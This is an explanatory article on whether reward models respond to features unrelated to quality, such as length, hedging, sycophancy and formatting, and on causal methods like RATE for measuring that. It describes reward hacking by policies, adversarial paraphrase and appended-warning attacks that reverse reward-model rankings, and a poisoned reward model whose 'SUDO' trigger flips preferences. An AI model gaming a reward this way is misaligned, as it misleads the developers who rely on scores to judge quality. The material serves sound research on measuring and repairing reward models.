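# Whether learned reward models can be shown to ignore features unrelated to quality

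## What would it mean for a reward model to ignore a feature?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, called a score, that estimates how good the response is. Companies that build large language models use reward models in place of human judges because training a language model requires far more judgments than people can give. Scores often rise with properties that don't make a response better, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. Researchers call these properties spurious features.

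If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with closing summaries that don't help the reader, a language model trained on those scores will tend to write such summaries. Researchers have published dozens of methods for making reward models ignore length, flattery or some other feature. Judging whether a method worked requires a definition of "ignore". The word has at least four possible meanings, and a reward model can satisfy some of them while violating others.

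### How a reward model learns

To train a reward model, developers have a language model write two responses to the same prompt and an annotator (a person or another model) pick the better one. The reward model is usually a converted language model. In the standard design, described by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, developers keep the body of the language model, which turns a text into a long vector of numbers, and attach a single linear layer that turns the vector into a score.

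The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to choices. It takes the margin, meaning the difference between the two scores, and converts it into a probability that the annotator prefers the first response. The conversion uses the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training then minimises

loss = −log σ( score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response ),

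averaged over all pairs. Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The margin is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores towards the opposite order nearly three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart in the first case. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, because only the margin enters the formula.

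This loss does not depend on why a response won. If the longer response won 70% of the time in a dataset, a crude model whose only input is length minimizes its average loss by giving the longer response a margin of 0.85 every time. This lowers the loss from 0.69, the value for pure guessing, to 0.61. The reduction is the same whether annotators valued the extra content or were merely impressed by the length.

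### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model, called the policy in this setting, writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution. KL divergence measures how far the new distribution is from the original, and the standard formula for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so sampling about sixty times as many responses adds only about four nats.

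Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The developer starts from a reference policy and adjusts the weights to maximise

average score − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy),

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting point. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual reason for the penalty: it discourages the policy from wandering far from the kind of text on which the reward model learned. The problem has an exact solution. At the optimum,

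new probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp( score / β ).

If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy favors the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. One experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses a β of 0.02, at which a bonus of a tenth of a point for an irrelevant feature would multiply the odds of a response by 148. Actual training runs stop well before the optimum, so these figures are limits rather than forecasts, but they show that whether an effect on the score is small depends on β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues stress.

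Developers want to increase the true reward, which is the actual quality of the responses, but they optimise a proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. Reward hacking is optimisation that raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Observing it requires measuring the true reward, and human judgements of quality are expensive, particularly when an experimenter needs them at many points in a training run.

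In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the need for human labelling by treating the score of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true measure of quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Ono and colleagues still use this setup in 2026. It has a serious weakness for studying spurious features, because the gold model is itself a learned reward model. If it rewards length, length counts as quality throughout the experiment, and a proxy that also rewards length appears to be correct.

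The scalar scorer described so far is one of several forms of reward model in use in 2026. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment and ends with a grade or a choice between two responses. A rubric scorer checks a response against a list of criteria, often one at a time, and adds up the points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant sources of supervision in fields where no program can check the answer. Where a program can check it, for example by running a unit test or comparing it with a known numerical result, developers often use that check as the reward. The definitions of "ignoring a feature" apply to all of these forms, but a generative judge may grade the same text differently on different runs, so its definitions must refer to its average grade.

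### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppose someone claims that a reward model ignores padding, where padding means a closing paragraph that restates the answer and adds no information. We assume for now that everyone agrees padding does not change the true reward.

In the weakest sense, a reward model ignores a feature if the feature is uncorrelated with the model's scores on test data. For padding, a tester would divide a fixed collection of prompts and responses, the audit distribution, into padded and unpadded responses and find the same average score in both groups. Suppose the unpadded responses have an average quality of 2 points and the padded ones 1 point, perhaps because writers with little to say tend to pad. A reward model that scores each response by its quality, plus one point for padding, will give both groups an average of 2, so the correlation is zero. Yet adding padding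 to an unpadded response without changing its quality raises its score by a full point.

The test can also fail a reward model that ignores the feature. On the same collection, a reward model that returned only the worth of each response would show a gap of one point and seem to punish padding, though it ignores padding. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) warn in *RATE* that the naive comparison can report a large effect for a feature to which the reward model is completely insensitive. So the correlation claim is weak, and a model can satisfy all the other claims and still fail it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out which correlations an invariant predictor must lack. Depending on the causal structure of the data, the prediction must be independent of the feature either across all items or only among items with the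 same true label.

A better claim is that the feature has no average causal effect. Here the tester compares counterfactual pairs, two responses that differ in the feature and in nothing else. Reber and colleagues define the effect as

E[ score with the feature − score without it ],

the mean change over all prompts and responses when only the feature changes. The model in the example fails at once, with an effect of +1. But consider a second reward model that adds a point for padding when the prompt asks for advice and subtracts a point when it asks for a fact. If the test contains equal numbers of both, the average effect is zero, although the score moves by a point in every single pair. A policy optimised against this model would learn to pad its advice and clip its facts. The average also depends on where the tester starts. Removing padding from responses that have it can give a different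 figure from adding padding to responses that lack it, and Reber and colleagues treat the two as separate quantities.

The next claim rules out such cancellation by requiring the score to stay the same on almost all counterfactual pairs. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance, and it is what "ignore" ordinarily means. "Almost all" has its mathematical sense, so exceptions may exist, but they have probability zero under the process that generates the data.

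This is a much stronger condition than any statement about averages, as an example by Fawkes and Evans (2023) in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* shows. A feature is either present or absent, and a hidden fair coin is tossed. The output is 1 if the feature is present or the coin lands heads, but not both, and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 half the time whether or not the feature is present, so its whole distribution is the same in both cases. Yet with the coin held fixed, switching the feature changes the output every time. Fawkes and Evans also show that the same observed frequencies are compatible with any rate of agreement between the outputs with and without the feature, from 0% to 100%, and prove that no set of statistical independences bounds that rate.

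Their theorem concerns data in which each item appears only once, either with the feature or without it. Reward models are easier to test, because a tester can run the model on any text and so can score the same item both with and without the feature. Writing the second version is hard, because a person or a language model told to remove only the padding will usually change something else too.

The strongest of the four claims drops the word "almost" and covers the worst case. The tester writes down a set of allowed edits, for instance every way of appending up to 200 words of restatement, and claims that

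| score before the edit − score after it | ≤ ε

for every response and every edit in the set. The number ε is a sensitivity bound, and a proof that the bound holds, or a statistical guarantee of it at a stated confidence, is a certificate. To see what this adds, imagine a third reward model that is indifferent to padding in all ordinary forms but gives 3 extra points when one particular filler sentence occurs five times in a row. No writer in the test data ever did that, and no rewriting tool would. The model passes on almost all pairs and fails in the worst case.

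That failure matters because optimisation can make the repeated sentence common. Suppose the reference policy would produce it once in a billion responses. With β at 0.1, the 3 extra points multiply its odds by e^30, roughly ten trillion, so almost every response contains it at the optimum. The policy-induced distribution, which is the distribution of responses that a policy actually produces, can therefore consist largely of text that the audit distribution lacked.

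The worst-case claim also has weaknesses. When ε is above zero, it permits small changes on every pair, which exact invariance forbids, so it is strictly stronger than exact invariance only when ε is zero. Even a bound of 0.1 permits the 148-fold shift in odds computed above when β = 0.02. The claim also covers only the edits on the list of allowed edits, which someone has to write.

### Whether a feature is unrelated to quality

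That list again assumes that everyone agrees which changes leave quality unchanged. Most people would agree about padding, but they do not agree about length, the feature researchers have studied most. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge, for the intended use, whether a given dependence is spurious. In one of their examples, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed product review, and other customers find the detail helpful. The customer's enthusiasm has then made the review more helpful, so a model that predicts helpfulness loses relevant information if it must disregard everything that enthusiasm caused.

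Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that much of the effect of length is legitimate in this way, because longer responses tend to contain more information. They split judged quality into desirability (correctness, consistency, absence of abuse), which does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. With GPT-4 as the judge, they compared ordinary responses with the same responses pasted three times over, and the tripled versions lost more often than they won. Responses written to be detailed beat the ordinary ones, which in turn beat responses written to be concise. This evidence suggests that the judge rewarded added information but not added length alone. However, Hu and colleagues measure information as entropy, which reflects how much information a text contains but not whether it is useful to the reader.

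The evidence from human experts is less clear. In the *JudgmentBench* study, practising lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality, and in 99.3% of the comparisons the better document was also longer. Yang and colleagues then kept each excellent document, had the weaker one rewritten to be longer than it, and brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further judgements. The share of judgements in favour of the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

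If the reversal flipped only the contribution of length, then length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, and everything else accounts for 7.0. That assumption is doubtful because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the model may have filled the extra space with useful analysis. The estimate is also imprecise, and the share due to everything else could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. We still don't know whether the lawyers responded to length or substance.

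There is stronger reason for suspicion in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between clinical answers with separate ratings on criteria that matter for patient safety. The preferred answers were systematically longer but often no better on those criteria.

More preference labels of the same kind would not settle whether a reward model ignores a feature. Suppose that in a dataset, every additional hundred words bring exactly one more useful fact. A reward function that gives half a point per fact and one that gives half a point per hundred words assign the same margin to every pair, so they have the same loss, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. Their margins differ only when a policy starts to write words without facts. Lamparth and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identifiability. They note that even in the ideal case, comparisons determine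 the reward only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and that in practice a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

Finer labels help only if they separate the features unrelated to quality from those that contribute to it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with human annotations, has a five-step scale for verbosity, and its guideline assigns the top step to very long responses whether the length comes from repetition or from insightful detail. An engineer who used that scale to remove the influence of verbosity would also remove the influence of insightful detail.

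Length is therefore a partly informative feature, since only some of its association with the score reflects quality. Under the formal definition that Lamparth and colleagues adopt, a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other listed features are fixed. Length generally does not meet this definition because it contributes directly to the true reward through completeness. It is also correlated with hedging and flattery.

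Requiring complete invariance to such a feature can be self-defeating. Fawkes and Evans prove that when every aspect of the input depends on the feature, the only invariant functions in almost all causal models with discrete variables are constants. For example, cutting a legal memo to ten words removes nearly everything in it, so a reward model that was exactly invariant to length over the whole range would come close to giving every memo the same score.

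Recent tests therefore set a weaker requirement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) drops neutrality towards length as a goal and requires only that length cause no difference in score when correctness is fixed. Its test gives a short correct answer, a long-winded correct answer and a wrong answer to each of a set of school mathematics questions. A reward model fails if verbosity alone leads it to rank the wrong answer above a correct one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two parts of length with two edits, one that adds filler to a complete answer and one that cuts a complete answer short. A judge that responds to length alone should favour the longer text both times, whereas a judge that responds to quality should favour it only when the shorter text has lost something. Three of the five language-model judges in that study did some of both, favouring answers with filler but also recognising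 the complete answer. Both designs depend on someone correctly deciding that the added sentences were worth nothing to the person who asked. If that decision is wrong, the test records a deserved reward as a bias.

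## Which irrelevant features do present reward models respond to?

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy. A benchmark supplies prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. Random guessing would give 50%. By late 2024, the leading models reached 95% on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that accuracy remains when the benchmark's text changes in ways that should not matter.

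The mathematics items gave the clearest result. In the original benchmark, every correct solution had its final answer in a typeset box, and every incorrect solution had it under the heading "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or the numbers. Accuracy fell from over 95% to as little as 73%. Scores fell for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones, as one would expect if the models had partly learned to reward the box.

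The swap is one of 28 transformations. Some add a fixed template, such as ten quotation marks on each side of the text or an empty phrase like "and true is true". Others imitate ordinary noise by adding typos, machine-translating the text into Spanish and back, or replacing Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Others, such as renaming the variables in a program, apply to only one field.

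Wu and colleagues applied these transformations to ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard of December 2024. Seven of the models output a score and three are generative judges, with sizes from 3 to 70 billion parameters. All ten were brittle regardless of size or type, and in many cases their accuracy fell below 50%. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

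Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model in the standard way. Its accuracy, averaged over the transformations, fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on everyday chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning tasks. On chat, a plain paraphrase by a language model lowered accuracy by only 5 points, compared with an average of about 16 for the other edits.

### How to read a fall in accuracy

Some of these edits change quality as well as wording. Putting ten quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning, but a reader could fairly mark it down for style, so a lower score is little evidence that the reward model is responding to an irrelevant feature. Wu and colleagues therefore mostly apply the same edit to both responses and check only whether the model still ranks them the same way. Suppose the better response is worth *a* points more than the worse one, and the edit lowers their real quality by *c*₁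 and *c*₂ points respectively. The correct ranking stays the same as long as *c*₁ − *c*₂ < *a*, which always holds when the edit harms both equally.

The assumption that a change damages both responses equally is fair for quotation marks but doubtful for deleting a random word. One prompt in the benchmark asks for two ocean animals. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one is a sentence that names three. Deleting "shark" would spoil the better response, while deleting "whales" would correct the worse one. Wu and colleagues choose a new random deletion whenever the resulting text scores too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the original, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

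A few transformations raise other difficulties. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of the working program and "good" to every line of the faulty one, so it treats the two programs differently by design. Another encodes the prompt in a simple cipher. A reward model that fails there may do so because it can't read the prompt, not because it responds to an irrelevant feature.

An edit that only destroyed information would push accuracy towards 50%, the level of guessing. Accuracy below 50% is harder to dismiss, because the model must be following some cue that favours the worse response more often than the better one.

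Ranking accuracy can understate how much a reward model responds to irrelevant features. If an edit turns 8% of pairs from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy drops by only 3 points even though 13% of the rankings have changed. Scores can also change a lot without changing the rankings. Wu and colleagues found large score shifts under edits that barely affected accuracy, and such shifts can still change a policy optimised against the model.

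### Length, hedging, agreement and order

A drop under 28 assorted edits shows that a model is fragile but often doesn't show which property it responds to. *One Bias After Another* instead tests chosen features one at a time, on five openly available reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of the study. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Evidence of this kind comes from open models because the companies behind the largest commercial systems generally don't release the reward models they train with.

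The table gives the main results. The hedging row averages over four question sets, and the last row concerns school mathematics.

| Measurement | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | Allen Llama 8B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer outscores wrong answer | 75.2% | 84.9% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 49.5% |
| Long correct answer outscores wrong answer | 67.7% | 71.0% | 67.5% | 56.2% | 83.7% |
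| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | 27.1 | 23.1 | 30.6 | 22.6 | 9.4 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 30.8% | 23.7% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy gap between first and last position (points) | 24.3 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 18.2 | 37.2 |

DeBERTa favoured longer answers, while the four newer models penalised them. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the short correct answers 171, and the long correct answers 477. DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the correct answers were short, but rewarded the long ones heavily. The penalty for length lowered the Allen model's accuracy by 25 points. A test that looked only for a preference for longer answers would have missed the bias in all four newer models. Their developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, and the study attributes the reversal to overcorrection.

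Part of the penalty may be justified, because the 8-billion-parameter language model that wrote the long versions was told to add explanation and context and could have added clutter or mistakes. The Skywork Llama model gave lower scores to the long mathematics solutions, but its scores rise with length on the varied responses in RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.27). These results are compatible because the correlation compares different responses, whose quality may vary with their length.

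To test hedging, the testers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They treat this phrase as relevant to quality. By their standard, a hedge may slightly lower a correct answer's score, should raise a wrong answer's score, and should never lift a wrong answer above a correct one. The models fell far short of this standard. On school mathematics, the Skywork Llama model ranked a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time, and it scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it in 0.7% of cases.

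The penalty for hedging was almost as strong on questions that the reward model itself got wrong, where doubt would have been appropriate. But on one set of general questions, the Allen model favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, requires more care to test because a user's opinion can be evidence. If a reward model cannot identify the correct answer on its own, scoring the user's suggestion highly may be sensible. The study therefore kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly without a suggestion, then added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. Agreement should have been 0% but ranged from 23.7% to 63.3%. The DeBERTa figure may reflect general instability more than sycophancy, because that model agreed only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested the *correct* answer to questions it had already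 got right.

The order effect depends on where the correct answer appears among the options listed in the prompt. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the other models were mostly more accurate when it came first. The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. For the Skywork Llama model, the accuracy gap was 24.3 points on school mathematics, 1.8 on a broad test of academic knowledge and zero on a third set.

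### Style and tone

*One Bias After Another* also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. It measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated that figure with the reward model's score. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in absolute value for every reward model. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in the score's rankings. This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because it is only a correlation, and some of the language models may write better answers.

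In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested an older reward model, from the same OpenAssistant family as DeBERTa, on rewritten responses. They instructed a language model to change the tone of about 1% of the pairs in Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness while keeping the meaning. The share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the human label fell from 74% to 71%.

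Among the properties Revel and colleagues tracked, only positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive. These effects are small: a 13% rise in the odds turns a 10% risk of error into one of about 11%. To guard against changes in quality, they analysed only pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same after the rewrite. Those labels are yes-or-no judgements by a language model, so a modest loss of quality would not change them.

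The same study reports 26% "alignment resistance", the share of the original, unedited pairs on which the reward model's ranking differed from the human label even after training on those pairs. This figure does not measure sensitivity to irrelevant features. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels. On pairs that the model ranked against the human label both before and after that training, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the label only 34% of the time.

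### Searching for a rewording that reverses the ranking

None of the edits so far depend on the model being tested. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for edits that make a particular model fail. It covers two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, the safety-trained Beaver-7B, and a model whose training data another team had poisoned.

The paraphrase search starts from a pair of responses that the reward model ranks correctly. It uses gradients to find the five positions in each response that most affect the scores, and GPT-4o rewords the text there under instructions to preserve the meaning. The reward model scores the new versions, and the process repeats until the ranking flips or 15 rounds have passed. On a dataset of harmlessness comparisons, the search reversed between 31% and 53% of the correct rankings, depending on the reward model.

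A simpler attack appends a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. The attack tried five such combinations and reversed 27% to 76% of correct rankings on the same data. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reversed 99.4% of Beaver-7B's correct rankings. But Beaver-7B had ranked only about one pair in seven correctly before the attack, so that percentage covers few pairs, and those may have been easy to reverse.

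The Skywork Llama model had a reversal rate of 41% under paraphrase, meaning that for 41% of the correctly ranked pairs, the search found at least one rewording that changed the ranking. The share of ordinary paraphrases that change the ranking may be different. The reversal rate is evidence about the worst case, provided that the edits left the true ranking intact.

Some of the edits may have changed the quality of the replies. In the study's example, a serious reply to a user who drinks to relax is rewritten to begin "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", while the worse reply keeps its friendly tone and gains a better closing question. The appended warnings are even less likely to have left quality unchanged, because an answer that tells its reader not to trust it is a worse answer, even when its facts are right. The attack also always adds the warning and the endorsement together,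 so the results can't show whether a reward model is rightly penalizing the warning or rewarding unearned self-praise.

The poisoned model is an unambiguous case, because its training had linked the word "SUDO" in the prompt to reversed preferences. Inserting that word flipped 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness data. Without the word, it was the most accurate of the four models on both datasets and the least affected by paraphrases and appended sentences, so a developer choosing among the four by those tests would have picked it.

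To explain the reversals, the study uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. It calls a feature unstable if the edit sharply changes the difference between the two responses on that feature. The study selects these features statistically and does not name them, so it does not identify which properties of a paraphrase cause the reversals. Word-by-word maps trace the influence to the appended sentences and to "SUDO", but for paraphrases it is spread over many words.

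In the poisoned model, suppressing the 200 features that the edits activated most restored 95.1% of the rankings that the backdoor had reversed, while suppressing 200 random features as a control restored 14.1%. For rankings reversed by appended sentences, the figures were 50.4% and 27.0%. For paraphrases, they were 35.4% and 34.8%, so there is little reason to think the selected features cause those reversals.

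The study's other repair is a small learned correction to the score, computed from all the features at once. For the Skywork Llama model on the harmlessness data, it restored 81.3% of the rankings that appended sentences had reversed, and 68.7% when the sentences used wording absent from the correction's training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of the original. But the correction restored only 20.5% of the rankings that paraphrases had reversed, and 17.8% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o.

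### Finding biases that are not on the list

Most of these tests start from a guess about which irrelevant features might affect the score. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, uses seven attributes that earlier research suggested, in areas such as length, formatting, confidence and agreement. Revel and colleagues concede that their approach cannot systematically identify irrelevant features. A reward model could pass every test and still reward an irrelevant feature that no one thought to test.

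Several groups now use language models to propose candidate biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that generates possible explanations for the difference in score between paired responses, filters them with counterfactual tests, and merges those that remain. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, it found six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning on data built from these candidates improved results on two bias benchmarks for all three reward models tested, which suggests that at least some of the candidates are real biases.

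A random sample of fifty pairs contains only a hundred responses, so about nine times in ten it will miss a cue that occurs in one response in a thousand. Methods that explain observed scores are therefore best at finding common biases, and would probably have missed the "SUDO" trigger.

Researchers can instead write the suspect feature into responses. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method from Lai and colleagues (2026) that starts with a few known biases of language-model judges. A second language model inserts the corresponding features into responses and uses the judge's failures to propose related biases. This can produce text that no sample would contain, but the search starts near what researchers already know.

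Automated search also produces false positives. If a system tests 100 features that have no effect at the usual 5% threshold, it will report about five biases by chance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* addresses this with paired tests and a correction for the number of hypotheses, though it looks for hidden biases in language models' decisions rather than in reward models.

No such correction can show whether a discovered feature is irrelevant to quality. For example, one of the six candidates from *RewardExplainer* is numerical uncertainty. A response should get no credit for a made-up "87% confident", but readers often need a well-founded probability.

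## How can the effect of one feature be separated from the rest?

Comparing average scores with and without a feature is misleading when the feature is correlated with something else that affects the score, as the padding example showed. Reber and colleagues give the case of a dataset in which the most negative texts also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores tone will then appear to penalise negative texts for their tone. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

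The right measure is the average causal effect, the mean change in score when only the feature changes. Reber and colleagues call it the average treatment effect (ATE), where the feature is the treatment. The average over responses that originally had the feature is the effect on the treated (ATT), and the average over responses that lacked it is the effect on the untreated (ATU). If a share p of the responses has the feature, ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU. A developer who worries that a policy will start padding its answers needs the ATU, and one who plans to remove padding from existing answers needs the ATT. Both require comparing each response with and without the feature, but the dataset contains only one version, so someone has to write the other.

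### Rewriting a response twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), uses a language model to try to isolate one feature. They told GPT-4o to make a response longer, or more positive, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o changed other things anyway, and nearly always corrected typos. One film review in their data began with a vowel and had scrambled spelling ("It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr"), and it scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. A tester who compared these two texts would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

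RATE avoids this by leaving the original out of the comparison:

1. Take a response that has the feature and have the language model remove it.
2. Have the language model put the feature back into the rewritten text.
3. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second.
4. For a response that lacks the feature, add it first and then remove it, and subtract the score of the second rewrite from that of the first.
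5. Average the differences over all responses.

In the example, the second rewrite again begins with a vowel but keeps the correct spelling. It scores −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect is zero.

The proof that this works splits the score into two parts. One part, A, depends on the feature and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. The other part, B, depends on whatever the rewriter may disturb, such as spelling and layout. The difference between the two rewrites is then

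[ A(with feature) − A(without) ] + [ B(one rewrite) − B(other rewrite) ].

If both rewrites draw their disturbances from the same distribution, the second bracket averages to zero, and the first bracket is the effect the tester wants to measure. The disturbances cancel only on average and can still be large in any single pair.

### When the errors do not cancel

The argument needs two assumptions, one of which is that the rewriter's errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Some of the examples in Reber and colleagues' paper violate this assumption. A response from Anthropic's public preference data lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. Told to make the response negative, GPT-4o wrote "unable to", which made the list false, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The rewrite back to a positive tone restored the true statement and scored 0.109. The two rewrites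 differ in truth as well as tone, so nobody can attribute the whole gap of 0.070 to tone. A second rewrite cannot correct this because the error appears only in the negative direction.

The same assumption fails if rewriting a text twice polishes it more than rewriting it once. Suppose the extra polish adds *d* points. For responses that started with the feature, the twice-rewritten text is the one with the feature, so RATE overstates the ATT by *d*. For the others, RATE understates the ATU by *d*. These errors cancel in the ATE only if exactly half the responses started with the feature.

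The other assumption is additivity, meaning that the effect of the rewriter's errors on the score must not depend on the feature. A reward model might, for example, give a point for bullet lists only when the surrounding prose is full of typos. If GPT-4o removes the typos in both rewrites, the list adds nothing to the score and RATE measures no effect, even though the list does add a point in the original responses with typos. Without additivity, RATE therefore measures the feature's effect on the rewriter's text, which may be quite unlike the text a policy writes.

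Other methods model the rewriter's errors. *BiasReducer* reserves a separate coordinate for changes that all its controlled rewrites share, so that it doesn't attribute them to length or confidence. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several language-model judges, distinguishes accidental changes to relevant content from other unintended changes. The paper proves that the error in the estimated nuisance directions is at most twice the ratio of the rewrite errors to the intended signal. By this bound, imperfect rewrites are tolerable if their side effects are small compared with the change the tester asked for.

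### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as merely sufficient, and see no reason in advance to expect that imperfect rewrites can give a causal estimate. The case for RATE therefore depends on tests in which the right answer is known or nearly known.

One experiment used IMDB film reviews, with typos added only to those that began with a vowel. The reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, should penalize typos but should not be affected by the first letter. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive comparison and the single-rewrite comparison both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

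Another test used a small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, in place of a reward model. Like a reward model, it turns a text into a number, and the length of a review should hardly affect that number. Reber and colleagues resampled the IMDB reviews so that the association between being positive and being long ranged from none to perfect. They give the sample size as 9,374, but the group sizes they list add up to 9,148. The naive estimate of length's effect closely followed the planted correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the RATE estimate didn't change.

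Another version of the experiment used 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset, sampled so that helpfulness correlated with complexity. The true effect of helpfulness on the score from ArmoRM, the reward model, is unknown, but it shouldn't change with the sampling. As the correlation increased, the naive estimate rose, while the RATE estimate stayed close to constant.

These results are good evidence that RATE removes correlations present in the data, but weaker evidence that it removes errors made by the rewriter. Typos are the easiest case because GPT-4o corrects them whichever way it is rewriting, so the assumption about direction holds automatically. None of the tests introduced an error that occurs in only one direction, like the false statement about the criminal justice degree.

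Instead of rewriting texts, a tester can also reweight existing ones, as Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) do in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. The weights give everything other than the feature the same distribution in texts with and without it. This requires a numerical summary of "everything other than the feature". A crude summary omits things that affect the outcome, but a rich one may almost reveal whether the feature is present, and then the few exceptions dominate the estimate. For example, a text without the feature gets a weight of 100 if 99% of texts in the same context have it. Lin and colleagues bound the error from whatever the summary omits, but the analyst has to supply two quantities in the bound by judgement. For reward models, rewriting is usually the better option, since a tester can score as many new texts as needed.

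### How much length bias remains

Reber and colleagues then applied both methods to several leading reward models. The naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to try to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

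The RATE paper prints eight randomly chosen length examples from a dataset of long-form explanations, which show where the difference comes from. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when each original is compared with its rewrite, but only 0.002 higher when the two rewrites are compared, as RATE does. In one example, a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives rose from 0.134 to 0.174 when GPT-4o lengthened it, but fell only to 0.163 when GPT-4o shortened it again. RATE attributes 0.010 of the increase to length and the remaining 0.029 to the rewriter's other changes.

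That example can also be read another way, because the shortened text still includes the point that the drives suit compact devices, which doesn't appear in the visible part of the original. If GPT-4o tends to leave such additions in place, the two rewrites differ less in length than natural long and short answers do, and RATE's estimate is small partly because the change in length was small. Treating length as a yes-or-no feature hides the size of that change. The finding is a strong objection to naive estimates of length bias, but it doesn't establish that the bias is negligible.

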